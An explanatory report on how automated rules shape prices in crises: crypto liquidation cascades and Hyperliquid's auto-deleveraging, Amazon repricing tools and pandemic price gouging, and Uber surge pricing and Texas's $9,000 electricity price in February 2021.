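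On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, crypto exchanges liquidated positions worth about $19.2 billion, according to CoinGlass data reported by Blockworks. CoinGlass ranked it the largest day of liquidations by more than $9 billion. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so the total is uncertain. CoinGlass attributed $10.31 billion to the much smaller exchange Hyperliquid and only $2.41 billion to Binance, according to LongPort. Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, argued that his exchange made the headlines because its public records allowed people to measure the damage there (CoinMarketMan's *When one liquidation triggers a thousand*).

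In a futures market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so if the loser's collateral runs out, part of the winner's gain goes unpaid. Hyperliquid's software first tries to sell the losing position in the market. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* explains that once the trader's equity falls below two-thirds of the required minimum, a fund financed by other customers takes over the position. If that is not enough, the exchange closes the positions of traders on the winning side, which is called auto-deleveraging. Traders who had bet on a fall must then buy back contracts, which provides the buyers that the market lacked. Chitra reports that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, across more than 19,000 accounts.

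These transfers take place outside the public market, so they don't push the price down further. That may be why the spiral was weaker than the total suggests. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) used Hyperliquid's trade records to estimate that each dollar of forced selling set off only another 10 to 20 cents, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2. Even at 20 cents, the loop would have enlarged the initial shock by a quarter. The exchange's backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling, and 88% of that selling was over within 30 minutes. The estimate leaves out sales that lowered prices on other exchanges and thereby set off more forced selling on Hyperliquid, so the true *k* for the whole market was probably higher. Still, Garcia Seuma attributes the severity to the size of the first shock, the number of positions in its path and the withdrawal of buyers.

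### Whose positions should the exchange close?

Traders who had been right about the market complained bitterly about the closures. Some had borrowed little, and others held their bet on a fall as a hedge. Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 seconds* points out that closing the profitable half of a hedge leaves the other half exposed, and software may then liquidate that too. Yet *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Hyperliquid's records which found that the exchange had bought back these positions near the market's lows. Many of the traders did better than if they had kept their positions through the rebound. They could not have known this at the time, and their results varied because the closures came in several waves.

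Most exchanges rank winning accounts by percentage profit multiplied by leverage (the size of the position divided by the account's equity), and close them one by one, starting with the highest score. Suppose Carol and Dan have each bet $100 that a price will fall. Carol has equity of $10 and a profit of 40%, so her score is 10 × 0.4 = 4. Dan has equity of $50 and a profit of 250%, so his score is 2 × 2.5 = 5. If the exchange needs to close $60, it takes all of it from Dan's position, and a 10% rise in the price will still bankrupt Carol. Campbell and colleagues propose cutting the most leveraged accounts first, and only until their leverage reaches a common level. Carol would then keep a position of $40 and could survive a rise of up to 25%. They prove that this minimises the exchange's risk in a market with a single asset, but hedged portfolios need a more elaborate version.

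The obvious alternative is to cut everyone's position by the same percentage, which Chitra argues is the fairest rule. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared the options by replaying the first large batch of closures in each of 18 Hyperliquid markets. The exchange had fully closed 12,333 of the 12,378 positions it affected.

| Rule | Share of cuts borne by the hardest-hit tenth of positions, by value | Remaining positions that would reach their margin limit within 24 hours | Uncovered loss above the safest rule |
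|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual closures | 65.5% | 1.18% | $1.10 million |
| Most leveraged first | 54.9% | 0.54% | none |
| Intermediate rule | 32.8% | 0.56% | $0.16 million |
| Same percentage for everyone | 10.0% | 1.40% | $1.32 million |

The intermediate rule cuts leveraged accounts more heavily but spreads some of the burden. It beats the actual closures on every measure here and is only slightly less safe than cutting the most leveraged first. However, the replay keeps later prices as they were and assumes that traders leave their remaining positions alone.

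It is harder to say how much the winners lost unnecessarily. In December 2025, Chitra put the excess at $650 million, according to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. After criticism, he revised his method to count only traders' profits, not their collateral, which lowered the estimate to between $45.0 million and $51.7 million. That is still about half the shortfall of about $100 million that the closures had to cover.

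### The case for forced sales, and ways to soften them

Lenders have good reason to insist on forced liquidation, because it limits their risk after a loss. Before the 5% fall, Ann's broker was safe unless her shares lost more than 20%. If it had not made her sell afterwards, a further fall of 16% would have used up her equity. The forced sale restores the margin to 20%. A lender without this right would demand more collateral from every customer or refuse to lend, and an exchange without it would let one customer's losses spread to the others.

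Improvising during a crisis can be worse than applying a rule that customers could read in advance, as Hyperliquid did. When soaring nickel prices threatened to exhaust the London Metal Exchange's default funds in March 2022, the exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made. Campbell and colleagues note that legal challenges and lasting damage to confidence followed.

Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, argues that the market largely withstood the crash, since $19 billion of liquidations did not cause a general breakdown like that of 2022. Wright works for LMAX Group, a trading company with an interest in that conclusion. Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, found that liquidity had only partly recovered 23 days later. In four of five Hyperliquid contracts, the amounts on offer at the best prices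 were still only 66% to 79% of their earlier level, although the gap between buying and selling prices had nearly returned to its earlier size.

Protecting the lender rarely requires selling everything at once. If Ann's broker had closed her whole position, it would have sold 95 instead of 20 and pushed the price down by 9.5% instead of 2%. Selling even the smaller amount in stages gives buyers time to arrive, though the lender bears the risk that the price falls further in the meantime. An auction can reach buyers who are not watching the market, if it has a sensible minimum price and bidders with cash.

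The price that triggers the sale also needs protection from distortion. In July 2026 an abnormal price for a contract tied to the chipmaker SK Hynix led Hyperliquid to liquidate 960 accounts with positions of about $57.4 million, according to LongPort. Seward & Kissel suggest using an index drawn from several exchanges, which is harder for one bad price to distort.

Larger buffers make forced sales less likely. If Ann had borrowed 70 instead of 80, the price could have fallen 12.5% before her broker had to sell anything. But she could have bought less with the same money, which is why exchanges competing for customers are tempted to keep buffers small. Lenders also have to raise buffers in calm times. If Ann's broker had raised its requirement from 20% to 25% during a panic, she would have had to sell 20 of shares even if their price had not moved.

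## What did online pricing software do in the pandemic and other disasters?

In the crashes described so far, sellers could not find buyers and software pushed prices down. In early 2020, by contrast, masks, hand sanitizer and toilet paper sold out, and the prices of what remained online rose steeply. Many sellers on Amazon and similar marketplaces use a repricing tool, a program that changes their prices as rivals' prices change. Such a tool can raise a price during a shortage without anyone deciding to. People also raise prices deliberately, and records from the pandemic seldom show whether a person or a tool was responsible.

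### How a repricing tool works

The seller chooses a rule and a range of prices. Amazon's own tool lets the seller match the price in the Buy Box, the default slot on a product page, or stay above or below it by a set amount or percentage. Other rules follow the lowest price on Amazon, the prices of other shops, or the seller's own sales. Government lawyers suing Amazon in a separate competition case said the Buy Box accounts for nearly 98% of sales, an even higher share than Chen and colleagues gave, according to the *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024).

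Other companies sell their own repricing tools. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that these tools commonly include a rule for undercutting rivals. Aura, one of these companies, warns customers that aggressive undercutting can start a "race to the bottom" and recommends strict minimum and maximum prices.

Pricing software that undercuts the lowest rival price mostly lowers prices in normal conditions. But each time a cheap seller runs out of stock, the lowest price among the remaining rivals can only stay the same or rise, and so can the price the software tries to undercut.

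Suppose Erin has a warehouse full of masks and a program that prices them one cent below her cheapest rival's, but never below $11 or above $80. Her three rivals set their prices by hand and never change them. Frank charges $12, Grace charges $15, and Henry, who has just started selling, charges $60. Buyers are taking any masks they can find.

| Event | Cheapest rival | Erin's price |
|---|---|---|
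| Everyone has stock | $12 | $11.99 |
| Frank sells out | $15 | $14.99 |
| Grace sells out | $60 | $59.99 |
| Henry sells out | none | $80, or still $59.99 |

By the third row, Erin's price is five times what it was, though no person has raised a price. Henry chose $60 for only his own few boxes, but Erin's program applied that price to a whole warehouse. If ten other sellers used similar programs, they would end up near $60 too. The price of the $23 million book rose over weeks as two programs reacted to each other, whereas here a single program makes the jump as soon as it detects that Grace has sold out.

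Repricing tools differ in what they do once every competitor has run out. According to SoStocked's *The Latest Update to Amazon's Automate Pricing Features*, many automatically raise the price to the seller's maximum. Amazon's tool may leave the price unchanged, which SoStocked counts as a drawback because the seller misses sales at higher prices. Amazon's tool can also follow prices at outside retailers when no other offer on Amazon fits the rule. The trade site ChannelX sees this as both a benefit and a risk, since the price will follow those retailers down as well as up.

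The ceiling therefore limits how high the price can go, and most sellers set it when it hardly matters. While Frank and Grace had stock, Erin could have set hers at $80 or $800 without noticing a difference. The maximum is optional in Amazon's tool. If a seller leaves it out, the tool keeps the offer from going significantly above recent prices, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*. That description is current, and the tool may have worked differently in early 2020.

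### Masks and sanitizer in early 2020

The economists Cabral and Xu studied what third-party sellers on Amazon charged for masks and hand sanitizer as the pandemic began. They compared daily prices from 2020 with Amazon's own prices for the same products in 2019, and separated sellers that had offered the product before the pandemic from new ones. One of their measures of scarcity was whether Amazon itself had run out.

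From mid-January to March 2020, third-party sellers charged on average 2.4 times Amazon's 2019 price for 3M masks. When Amazon was out of stock, new sellers raised their prices by an estimated 178%, and continuing sellers by 56.7%. The results were similar for Purell hand sanitizer and with other measures of scarcity.

Cabral and Xu attribute the difference to reputation. A seller that expects to be in business next year has customers and ratings to lose, unlike a newcomer selling a stockpile of masks. George Akerlof used the same idea in 1980 to explain why employers may avoid paying less than a fair wage even when many people are looking for work.

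Reputation is a plausible explanation, but new and established sellers probably differed in other ways too. A newcomer may have bought its masks at February's wholesale prices, while an established seller was still selling older stock. High prices were also part of what attracted newcomers, so more of them will have intended to charge a lot. And an established seller with a repricing tool may have still had a price cap set in calmer months, which would limit its prices whether or not it was concerned about its reputation.

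Even on this interpretation, the restraint was partial. Prices still rose by more than half, which is above the limit in those American states that cap increases at a set percentage. A program designed to win the Buy Box also doesn't account for its owner's reputation, so a seller's concern about reputation has no effect on the program's prices until someone lowers the price ceiling or switches the program off.

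Cabral and Xu suggest barring new sellers from charging more than continuing ones. The rule is simple enough to automate, and a marketplace already knows which sellers are new. Continuing sellers, whose pricing was more restrained, would set the limit. But the rule would fail when it was most needed, because the continuing sellers in the study had mostly run out of stock by early March. With no current price to compare against, the marketplace would have to use an old one.

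### Amazon's own prices

Amazon itself also charged more, as did third-party sellers. *Prime Gouging* (Harman, 2020), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, used price-history sites to track essential goods on Amazon and separated what Amazon sold from what others sold there. Several of the report's percentages give the new price as a share of the old, which overstates the rise by 100 percentage points, so the rises below come from its dollar figures.

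| Sold by Amazon | Price in the pandemic | Comparison price | Source of comparison | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfectant carpet spray | $13.04 | $6.99 | Amazon, earlier | 87% |
| 100 nitrile gloves | $29.95 | $8.91 | Amazon, earlier | 236% |
| Dial hand soap | $7.00 | $1.49 | Amazon, recent low | 370% |
| 8 rolls of Scott toilet paper | $36.39 | $6.89 | Other retailers | 428% |
| 8 bags of Pillsbury flour | $80.35 | $18.88 | Other retailers | 326% |
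| Corn starch, 6.5 ounces | $8.99 | $0.89 | Other retailers | 910% |

The carpet spray is the most convincing case, although its rise is the smallest. Amazon had sold it at $6.99 for over five years and began charging $13.04 on 19 March 2020. The corn starch is much weaker evidence, because a shop that packs and posts one 89-cent box has costs that a supermarket does not, and because the high price dates from 1 February, before any state had declared an emergency. The choice of comparison price matters just as much for goods from third-party sellers. A bag of rice at $19.99 cost 541% more than at other retailers but only 55% more than it had on Amazon before the pandemic. Harman also picked products because their prices had jumped, and generally compared a high price with a low one, so the report shows that large rises happened but not how common they were.

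Where Harman found the same product sold by both Amazon and third-party sellers, the third parties charged more. Amazon charged up to $19.87 for ten pounds of King Arthur flour that sold elsewhere for $6.27, and third-party sellers on its site asked as much as $59.

Amazon said publicly that price gouging had no place in its store and blamed "bad actors" among its third-party sellers. That does not account for the products in the table, which Amazon sold itself. In May 2020 the company called for a federal law against price gouging that would apply to "the party who actually sets the price". Harman objected that this would protect Amazon from liability for what other sellers charge. The proposed wording also leaves unclear who is responsible when a program sets the price.

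### Software or people?

Both studies recorded prices but not how sellers set them. Chen and colleagues' method of detecting repricing tools from outside requires frequent snapshots of all the offers for a product, and it can't show whether a seller approved of the resulting price.

Lawyers who advise companies took seriously at the time the possibility that pricing tools could raise prices by accident. Cooley's *COVID-19* (2020) warned that a badly configured or unmonitored tool could cause price spikes without the seller's knowledge. *Price Gouging and Dynamic Pricing*, which Phair and Marcus wrote for an association of large retailers, says that the growing use of such tools sometimes led to unintended spikes. Both law firms had potential clients who would benefit from that explanation, and Cooley gives no example. Erin's case shows that accidental increases happen, but nobody has measured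 how much of the 2020 rise in prices they explain.

Some of the price increases were clearly human choices. Starting to sell masks took a person who bought stock and listed it, usually with a good idea of what it would sell for. Accidental increases are more likely among established sellers, whose pricing tools were running before the shortage began. A price that doubles overnight may be an accident, but Amazon's carpet spray was still marked up in August, and by then someone had either accepted the price or failed to check it for five months.

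Software could account for nearly all of the rise in air fares before Hurricane Irma in September 2017. As Florida prepared to evacuate, travellers posted pictures of fares several times the usual level, and airlines denied gouging. Both could have been right, because airlines divide the seats on a flight into groups at different fares, and the booking system offers the cheapest group that still has seats. Suppose a flight has 50 seats at $150, 50 at $300 and 50 at $700. In a normal week it may leave with most of the $700 seats empty. In an evacuation the first 100 seats sell within an hour and the next family is asked for $700 each, although the airline has not changed any fare. The price rises for the same reason as in the example of Erin's masks, except that here cheap seats run out instead of cheap rivals. Several airlines, including JetBlue and American, then capped fares on flights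 out of the storm's path, which shows that people could override the system quickly once they chose to.

After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California law limited most rent increases to 10% during the emergency, but tenants soon found many listings with larger increases. In one of the first cases that the state's attorney general brought, an estate agent allegedly raised the rent on a house after a couple who had lost their home applied for it. If so, a person decided on the increase after learning who the applicants were, and a limit in a pricing program would not have prevented it.

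### How Amazon policed its sellers

Amazon's Fair Pricing Policy prohibits a price "significantly higher than recent prices offered on or off Amazon" but gives no percentage. On 23 March 2020 the company said that automated systems were finding and removing unfairly priced items. By mid-April it had reported removing more than half a million offers and suspending over 6,000 accounts, and had passed information about sellers to 42 state attorneys general.

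Amazon acted late against high prices in the pandemic. Cabral and Xu observed steep increases from mid-January to mid-March, and suggest that Amazon may have started using its systems only shortly before announcing them. People had already complained about the price of bottled water on Amazon during Hurricane Irma, including one offer at $99.99 a case. Harman says the company took no action and told customers to contact customer service. The systems also missed some high prices once they were running. Harman found a third-party offer of 18 rolls of toilet paper for $100 from June to August 2020, when a similar offer had recently cost $26.24.

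Amazon's sweep against price increases also caught or frightened off sellers who may have done nothing wrong. Fortune (2020) reported that consultants who help merchants avoid suspension had more calls than they could easily handle. One, former Amazon employee Chris McCabe, heard from hundreds of merchants and advised dozens to stop selling the affected products because the rules were unclear. He said the sweep scared many people away from selling wipes and toilet paper. Amazon said it was targeting clearly egregious increases and would investigate if a seller reported an error. Consultants like McCabe earn their living from suspended sellers, and nobody outside Amazon knows how many suspensions were mistakes.

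A program that checks for gouging by looking only at prices will inevitably make some mistakes. A shop might buy masks at $5 and sell them at $8. If its supplier then raises the price to $12 and the shop charges $15, it still makes $3 a mask. A second shop that bought its masks at $5 in December and also charges $15 makes $10. Most laws against gouging let sellers pass on higher costs, so they would treat the two shops differently. To protect the first shop, a marketplace has to ask for invoices, but it can't read half a million sets of them in a week. It could reduce the harm from each error by hiding an offer until the seller responds and suspending only the accounts of sellers who can't explain their prices.

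Removing an offer also takes the goods off sale. According to Cabral and Xu, most new sellers left because of Amazon's crackdown, at a time when Amazon and the continuing sellers had largely run out of masks. Whether buyers were better off with no masks than with masks at three times the price depends on whether such prices attract more supply.

Today, when Amazon disqualifies an offer from the Buy Box because of its price, Amazon's software can send the seller's software a message with several reference prices. These include the current Buy Box price, a threshold based on outside competitors, and the product's average selling price over 60 days. The seller's software can then lower the price to fit, without human involvement or an account suspension.

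Reference prices of this kind work well against a sudden spike but become less effective in a long emergency. If a product sells steadily at $10 and then at $30, its 60-day average is $20 after a month and $30 after two, at which point the crisis price is treated as normal. If each sale counts equally, panic buying makes the average rise even sooner. A reference price fixed at its pre-emergency level would avoid this, but it would penalise sellers more and more as their costs rose.

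### Can an automatic price match make a seller liable?

The main lawsuit over Amazon's pandemic prices began in July 2021 in a federal court in Seattle. Shoppers want to sue on behalf of everyone who overpaid. One of them paid $39.97 for two pounds of yeast, 469% more than it had cost on 31 January 2020. Another paid $90 for disinfectant wipes that Amazon itself supplied, a rise of 65%.

Part of their complaint alleges that Amazon's repricing service adjusts prices to follow competitors' prices, so if competitors raise theirs for any reason, including gouging, prices on Amazon rise too. It also alleges that Amazon could simply have switched the service off for the products concerned. No court has tested these allegations at a trial.

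Washington has no statute against price gouging, so the shoppers rely on its general ban on unfair business practices. The federal judge asked the state's Supreme Court whether that ban could cover their claim. In August 2024, Justice Whitener (2024) wrote for the court in *Greenberg v. Amazon.com, Inc* that price gouging may be unfair, but that a price rise of 15% or more after an emergency declaration is not automatically unfair. The court accepted three tests of unfairness: whether a practice offends established public policy, whether it is unethical or oppressive, and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers.

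No court appears to have decided whether an automatic match makes a seller liable, but blaming the program is a weak defense under those criteria. Consumers suffer the same injury whether a person or a rule set the price. Automation might help a seller argue that it did not act unethically, though less so if it knew about the increase and left the program running. Proskauer's *Online Marketplaces Could Expose Third-Party Sellers to Price Gouging Liability* (2021) reached a similar view about state laws that excuse price increases caused by higher costs. The seller has to substantiate the higher cost, and pointing to an algorithm may not be enough. A record of matches shows what a rival charged, not what the seller paid for the goods.

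It can also be unclear who the seller is. Under "Sold by Amazon", a supplier accepts a guaranteed minimum and Amazon sets the price. Proskauer thought courts might treat Amazon as the seller in that case, but the supplier might be liable too. In an ordinary third-party sale, the third party chooses the pricing rule and its limits, Amazon may run the software that applies them, and the price that triggers a change may come from a shop that neither controls.

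Sellers have challenged state price-gouging laws in court. In 2020 a merchants' group persuaded a federal judge in Kentucky to block the state's attorney general from enforcing its law against people who sold on Amazon. The judge reasoned that Kentucky would in effect be regulating prices in other states. An appeals court lifted the order the following year.

In Seattle, Amazon tried again to have the shoppers' case dismissed, arguing that Washington's law was too vague to apply to prices. Judge Robert Lasnik rejected that argument on 5 January 2026 and found it plausible that shortages and health orders had left shoppers with no meaningful choice, as Reuters' *Amazon must face price gouging lawsuit, US judge rules* (2026) reports. The shoppers' law firm, Hagens Berman, says he also cited internal documents showing that Amazon understood what price gouging was.

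The two sides are now fighting over lost documents. In September 2025 Lasnik wrote that there was no dispute that evidence had been lost, and ordered Amazon to disclose what it had told staff to preserve. The shoppers asked for sanctions that December, and Amazon opposed them in May 2026, calling the allegations baseless, according to Law360's *Steinberg et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. The case was still open in November 2026. Some of Amazon's internal records may be gone, and those records are the most likely place to learn whether a program or a person set a particular price in the spring of 2020.

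## Do emergency price rises bring in supply?

Amazon removed high-priced masks from sale in the spring of 2020. Whether this helped buyers depended on the effect those prices would have had. Economists usually give two reasons for letting prices rise in an emergency. Higher prices lead each buyer to take less, so the stock reaches more people, and they let suppliers earn more by bringing in extra. The first effect starts at once, but the second requires suppliers who can respond before the emergency ends.

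Suppose a storm doubles the amount of bottled water that people in a town want to buy at the usual price. Suppose also that each 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 0.5% and increases deliveries by about *s* per cent. The price then settles at 2 to the power 1/(0.5 + *s*) times its old level. If *s* is 0.5, the price doubles and shops sell 41% more water. If a flood has cut the roads and *s* is zero, the price quadruples and shops sell the same amount as before. The price therefore rises more when supply responds less to it. In the flooded town, the higher price still affects who gets the water, and it moves money from buyers to sellers.

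### How surge pricing works

Surge pricing automatically raises prices when demand exceeds nearby supply. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes how it worked at the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. When riders outnumbered the free cars in an area, an algorithm chose a multiplier for the standard fare. At a multiplier of 1.8, a $20 trip cost $36. The rider had to accept the higher price before the app sent the request to drivers. Drivers chose their own hours and received most of the extra money.

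A price rise can increase the number of trips drivers complete even if no extra drivers turn up, because it puts some riders off and so keeps pickups short. If every nearby car is busy, the app sends cars from farther away, and drivers spend time travelling to passengers that they could have spent carrying them. With a ride of 15 minutes, a driver who takes 2.6 minutes to reach each passenger can complete 3.4 trips an hour. If each pickup takes 8 minutes, the driver can complete only 2.6 trips an hour, or 23% fewer.

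Those two waiting times come from two nights in New York that Hall and colleagues compared. On 21 March 2015, Ariana Grande played a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden. Afterwards, the number of people opening the app nearby rose to four times its normal level. Over the next 75 minutes, the surge multiplier was above 1 for 35 minutes and never exceeded 1.8. A few months earlier, on New Year's Eve, a fault switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes, starting at 1:24 a.m.

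| | After the concert | New Year's Eve, during the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Between 1 and 1.8 | Fell from 2.7 to 1 |
| Active drivers nearby | Up to twice the earlier number | No data |
| Average wait | 2.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Share of requests completed | Unchanged | Fell steeply |

It is unclear how steeply completed requests fell. Hall and colleagues write in the paper that most riders were left without a ride, but in the abstract on Uber's website they put the share of unfulfilled requests at 25%. Business Insider read the paper's chart as showing that drivers completed fewer than 20% of requests. The 25% in the abstract may be the share of requests that were fulfilled, which would roughly fit the other two accounts.

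The New Year's Eve fault is good evidence that the price was rationing rides, because it removed surge pricing without changing how many people wanted to get home. It is much weaker evidence about supply, because it also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were active, and the paper could report only that their number "likely dwindled". The number of drivers did double after the concert, but they may have known when the show would end and come for the easy pickups rather than the higher fares. Interest in rides quadrupled, so supply met demand partly because some people closed the app. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Uber did not pay Nosko, a University of Chicago economist, but gave him access to its data.

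Another fault, which hid the map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities, provides better evidence on how drivers respond. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, a study on Uber's website, compared their movements with those of drivers who could still see the map. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, so surge pricing moves cars quickly. But drivers who head for one district leave another, so moving them helps more after a concert than when everyone in a city needs to leave.

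Riders pay more under surge pricing, but they can still gain overall if ordinary taxis can't meet demand at busy times, according to a mathematical model by Gérard Cachon, Kaitlin Daniels and Ruben Lobel described in Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber’s surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017). *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimated the gain by comparing surge pricing with a uniform price set at the level Uber would choose. For every $100 of gross revenue, surge pricing left riders $3.57 better off and drivers $0.98 worse off, and reduced Uber's current profit by $0.50. Riders at all income levels gained, which is evidence against the view that surge pricing serves only the rich. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most. These estimates are averages over normal trade and may not hold in an emergency, when conditions differ for both riders and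 drivers.

### Surge pricing during two attacks

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people rushed to leave the business district. Uber's algorithm raised fares as requests increased, just as it would have after a concert. Fares reportedly reached four times their earlier level (CNNMoney, 2014), and a spokesperson defended them as a way to bring in drivers. According to The Conversation's *How does Uber’s surge pricing work and how ethical is it?*, Uber backed down within an hour of its first message. The company had promised to cap emergency prices after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but it did not apply that cap in Sydney.

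Uber then made rides out of the district free and refunded the higher fares. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) wrote on Uber's behalf that surge pricing had started automatically and that not stopping it immediately "was the wrong decision".

The company was still slow in London on 3 June 2017, when three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then attacked people with knives. The first emergency calls came at 10:08 p.m., and police shot the attackers dead within eight minutes. Uber said it had switched off surge pricing near the attack by 10:50, 42 minutes after the first call, and across central London by 11:40, 92 minutes after it, according to CNNMoney's *Uber criticized for surge pricing after London terror attack* (2017). HuffPost reported that fares appeared to stay high for up to two hours and more than doubled in many cases. Elvidge (2017), Uber's London manager, said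 in *London Bridge Attack* that the company had acted "immediately" on hearing of the incident and that rides from around the area would be free. Uber could have acted immediately and still taken until 10:50 if its staff took half an hour to hear of the attack.

Uber published no driver counts for either night, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher fares brought in more cars. There is reason to expect a weaker response than after a concert, because some drivers will avoid a district with an armed attacker in it and police close roads. Higher fares may also draw drivers into danger. Rationing by price is harder to justify too, because a person fleeing an attack may have no safe alternative, while a concert-goer who finds the fare too high can walk to the subway or wait half an hour.

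A company can pay drivers more without charging riders more. If the normal fare is £10 and the multiplier is 2.1, the company would pay an extra £11 a ride, or £110,000 for 10,000 rides. Drivers would keep whatever incentive they have to come, but higher fares would no longer ration the rides. The app would then send cars to whoever asked first, including people far from the attack who could easily wait. Giving priority to requests from nearby would largely solve this problem.

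### The $9,000 price in Texas

Uber's staff overrode a price their software had set too high, and in February 2021 the Texas electricity regulator overrode one it thought was too low.

Electricity is hard to store, so power plants must produce it at nearly the moment people use it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for about 90% of the state's customers and runs the wholesale market. A megawatt-hour, roughly what an American home uses in a month, can cost as little as $30 there. When reserves run low, a formula raises the price, up to a maximum of $9,000 in 2021. The Texas Court of Appeals' *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas* (2023) explains that Texas pays plants only for the energy they sell. A plant that runs for a few hours a year has to recover its costs in those hours.

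In the early hours of 15 February, extreme cold shut down plants so quickly that ERCOT had to cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2021). Yet the wholesale price that day was at times only about $1,200. The head of the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, concluded that the pricing formula left out customers whom ERCOT had already cut off, in effect treating the blackout as a fall in demand. A staff summary of the Texas Supreme Court case *Pub. Util. Comm’n of Tex. v. Luminant Energy Co.* gives the same explanation.

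The regulator ordered ERCOT to include the missing demand, reasoning that scarcity is at its maximum when customers are losing power. At 10:15 that evening, ERCOT complied by changing one existing input to its pricing software to 19,000 megawatts, the amount of demand it had cut off, which pushed the price to the cap. For two days the input roughly followed the size of the blackouts. But it stayed at 20,000 megawatts from 8:45 p.m. on 17 February until 9 a.m. on 19 February, even though ERCOT was reconnecting customers and withdrew its last blackout instruction at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February.

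London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021) removed the adjustment and recalculated the prices.

| Date | Average price charged | Estimated price without the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February, from 10:15 p.m. | $9,000 | $5,168 |
| 16 February | $9,000 | $4,194 |
| 17 February | $9,000 | $2,614 |
| 18 February | $9,000 | $758 |
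| 19 February, until 9 a.m. | $8,840 | $965 |

Vistra, a power company with a stake in lower prices, paid for the study. But the method was fairly mechanical because ERCOT publishes its rules and data. The formula would have produced very high prices at the height of the emergency even without an order, and most of the order's effect came later, as the shortage eased.

Potomac Economics (2021), the independent monitor of the Texas market, objected to the $9,000 price only for the last 33 hours, after the blackout orders had ended. It estimated that the price overvalued energy by $16 billion over those hours. A correction would not have saved consumers that much, because many suppliers owned plants or had agreed prices in advance. The monitor's full set of corrections, which included a smaller one for reserve services, would have moved $5.1 billion between companies.

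About $1 billion of this compensated generators for energy that nobody needed. Generators offered more power below $9,000 than ERCOT could use, and its rules entitled them to the profit they missed by not producing more at the official price. A high price can't draw in useful supply when the market already has a surplus. ERCOT probably held the price at $9,000 to keep plants from shutting down while the grid was still fragile. It would have been cheaper to cover the losses of any plant whose costs exceeded its income at the corrected price, and the monitor said it would not oppose such payments if the regulator corrected the prices.

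### What the price could do while plants were frozen

Power plants had a very strong incentive to produce during the blackouts. In *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design*, Cramton (2022) calculates that a 1,000-megawatt gas plant could have earned $927 million over the 103 hours of the crisis, nearly the cost of building a new one. Prices had also reached the cap the weekend before, so owners had warning that high prices were possible. Even so, plants with about 30,000 megawatts of capacity, mostly gas-fired, were offline in a system whose usual winter peak was 66,000 megawatts. Cramton, who sat on ERCOT's board until 2021, defends the market's design but accepts that price alone could not balance supply and demand in such an emergency.

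The causes were mostly physical. FERC attributes 44.2% of unplanned plant failures across the region to freezing and 31.4% to fuel problems, chiefly with natural gas. Some gas wells and pipelines had lost electricity, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants. An owner with frozen instruments or no gas could not produce more power at $9,000 than at $1,200.

The higher price may have helped a little. With gas approaching $100 per million British thermal units, a plant that burns eight million units per megawatt-hour would spend $800 on fuel alone. At a power price of $1,200 per megawatt-hour, a less efficient plant or one paying more for gas might have stopped. The higher price also gave factories a reason to shut down and leave power for others, but most homes paid fixed rates and had no such reason. Cramton recommends encouraging customers to respond to prices, so that demand surges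 less in cold snaps.

Supply could have responded much more in the years before the storm. According to FERC, protecting four types of component from ice could have cut outages in ERCOT's area by 67%. Cramton counts the freezes of 1962, 1983 and 1989 as comparable, which makes four in 72 years including this storm, or one every 18. If the reward for running were the same in each, a 1,000-megawatt plant that could run through them would gain an average of about $51 million a year, which should pay for a lot of insulation.

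Many owners still did not prepare well enough. They may have underestimated the chance of such a storm, or expected to have no gas anyway. FERC found that 81% of freeze-related failures happened at temperatures above the plants' stated design limits, so some owners probably overestimated their equipment. The $9,000 price appears only during a shortage, but a single owner can profit from it by being ready when others are not. An argument published in Utility Dive, that the price can't reward owners for preventing a shortage, therefore goes too far. Still, the reward shrinks as more owners prepare, and it probably disappears before the whole system is safe.

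Some households paid the wholesale price directly through a company called Griddy, which charged a fee of $9.99 a month. The Texas Tribune's *Griddy Energy customers may be off the hook for exorbitant energy bills* (2021) reports that Griddy charged about 29,000 customers a total of $29 million for the storm. That is an average of $1,000 each, and some bills exceeded $15,000. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, an electric furnace drawing ten kilowatts costs $90 an hour to run. Turning it off saves a family that money but leaves them without heat in a deadly freeze. Many customers learned the cost after Griddy had automatically charged their cards or bank accounts.

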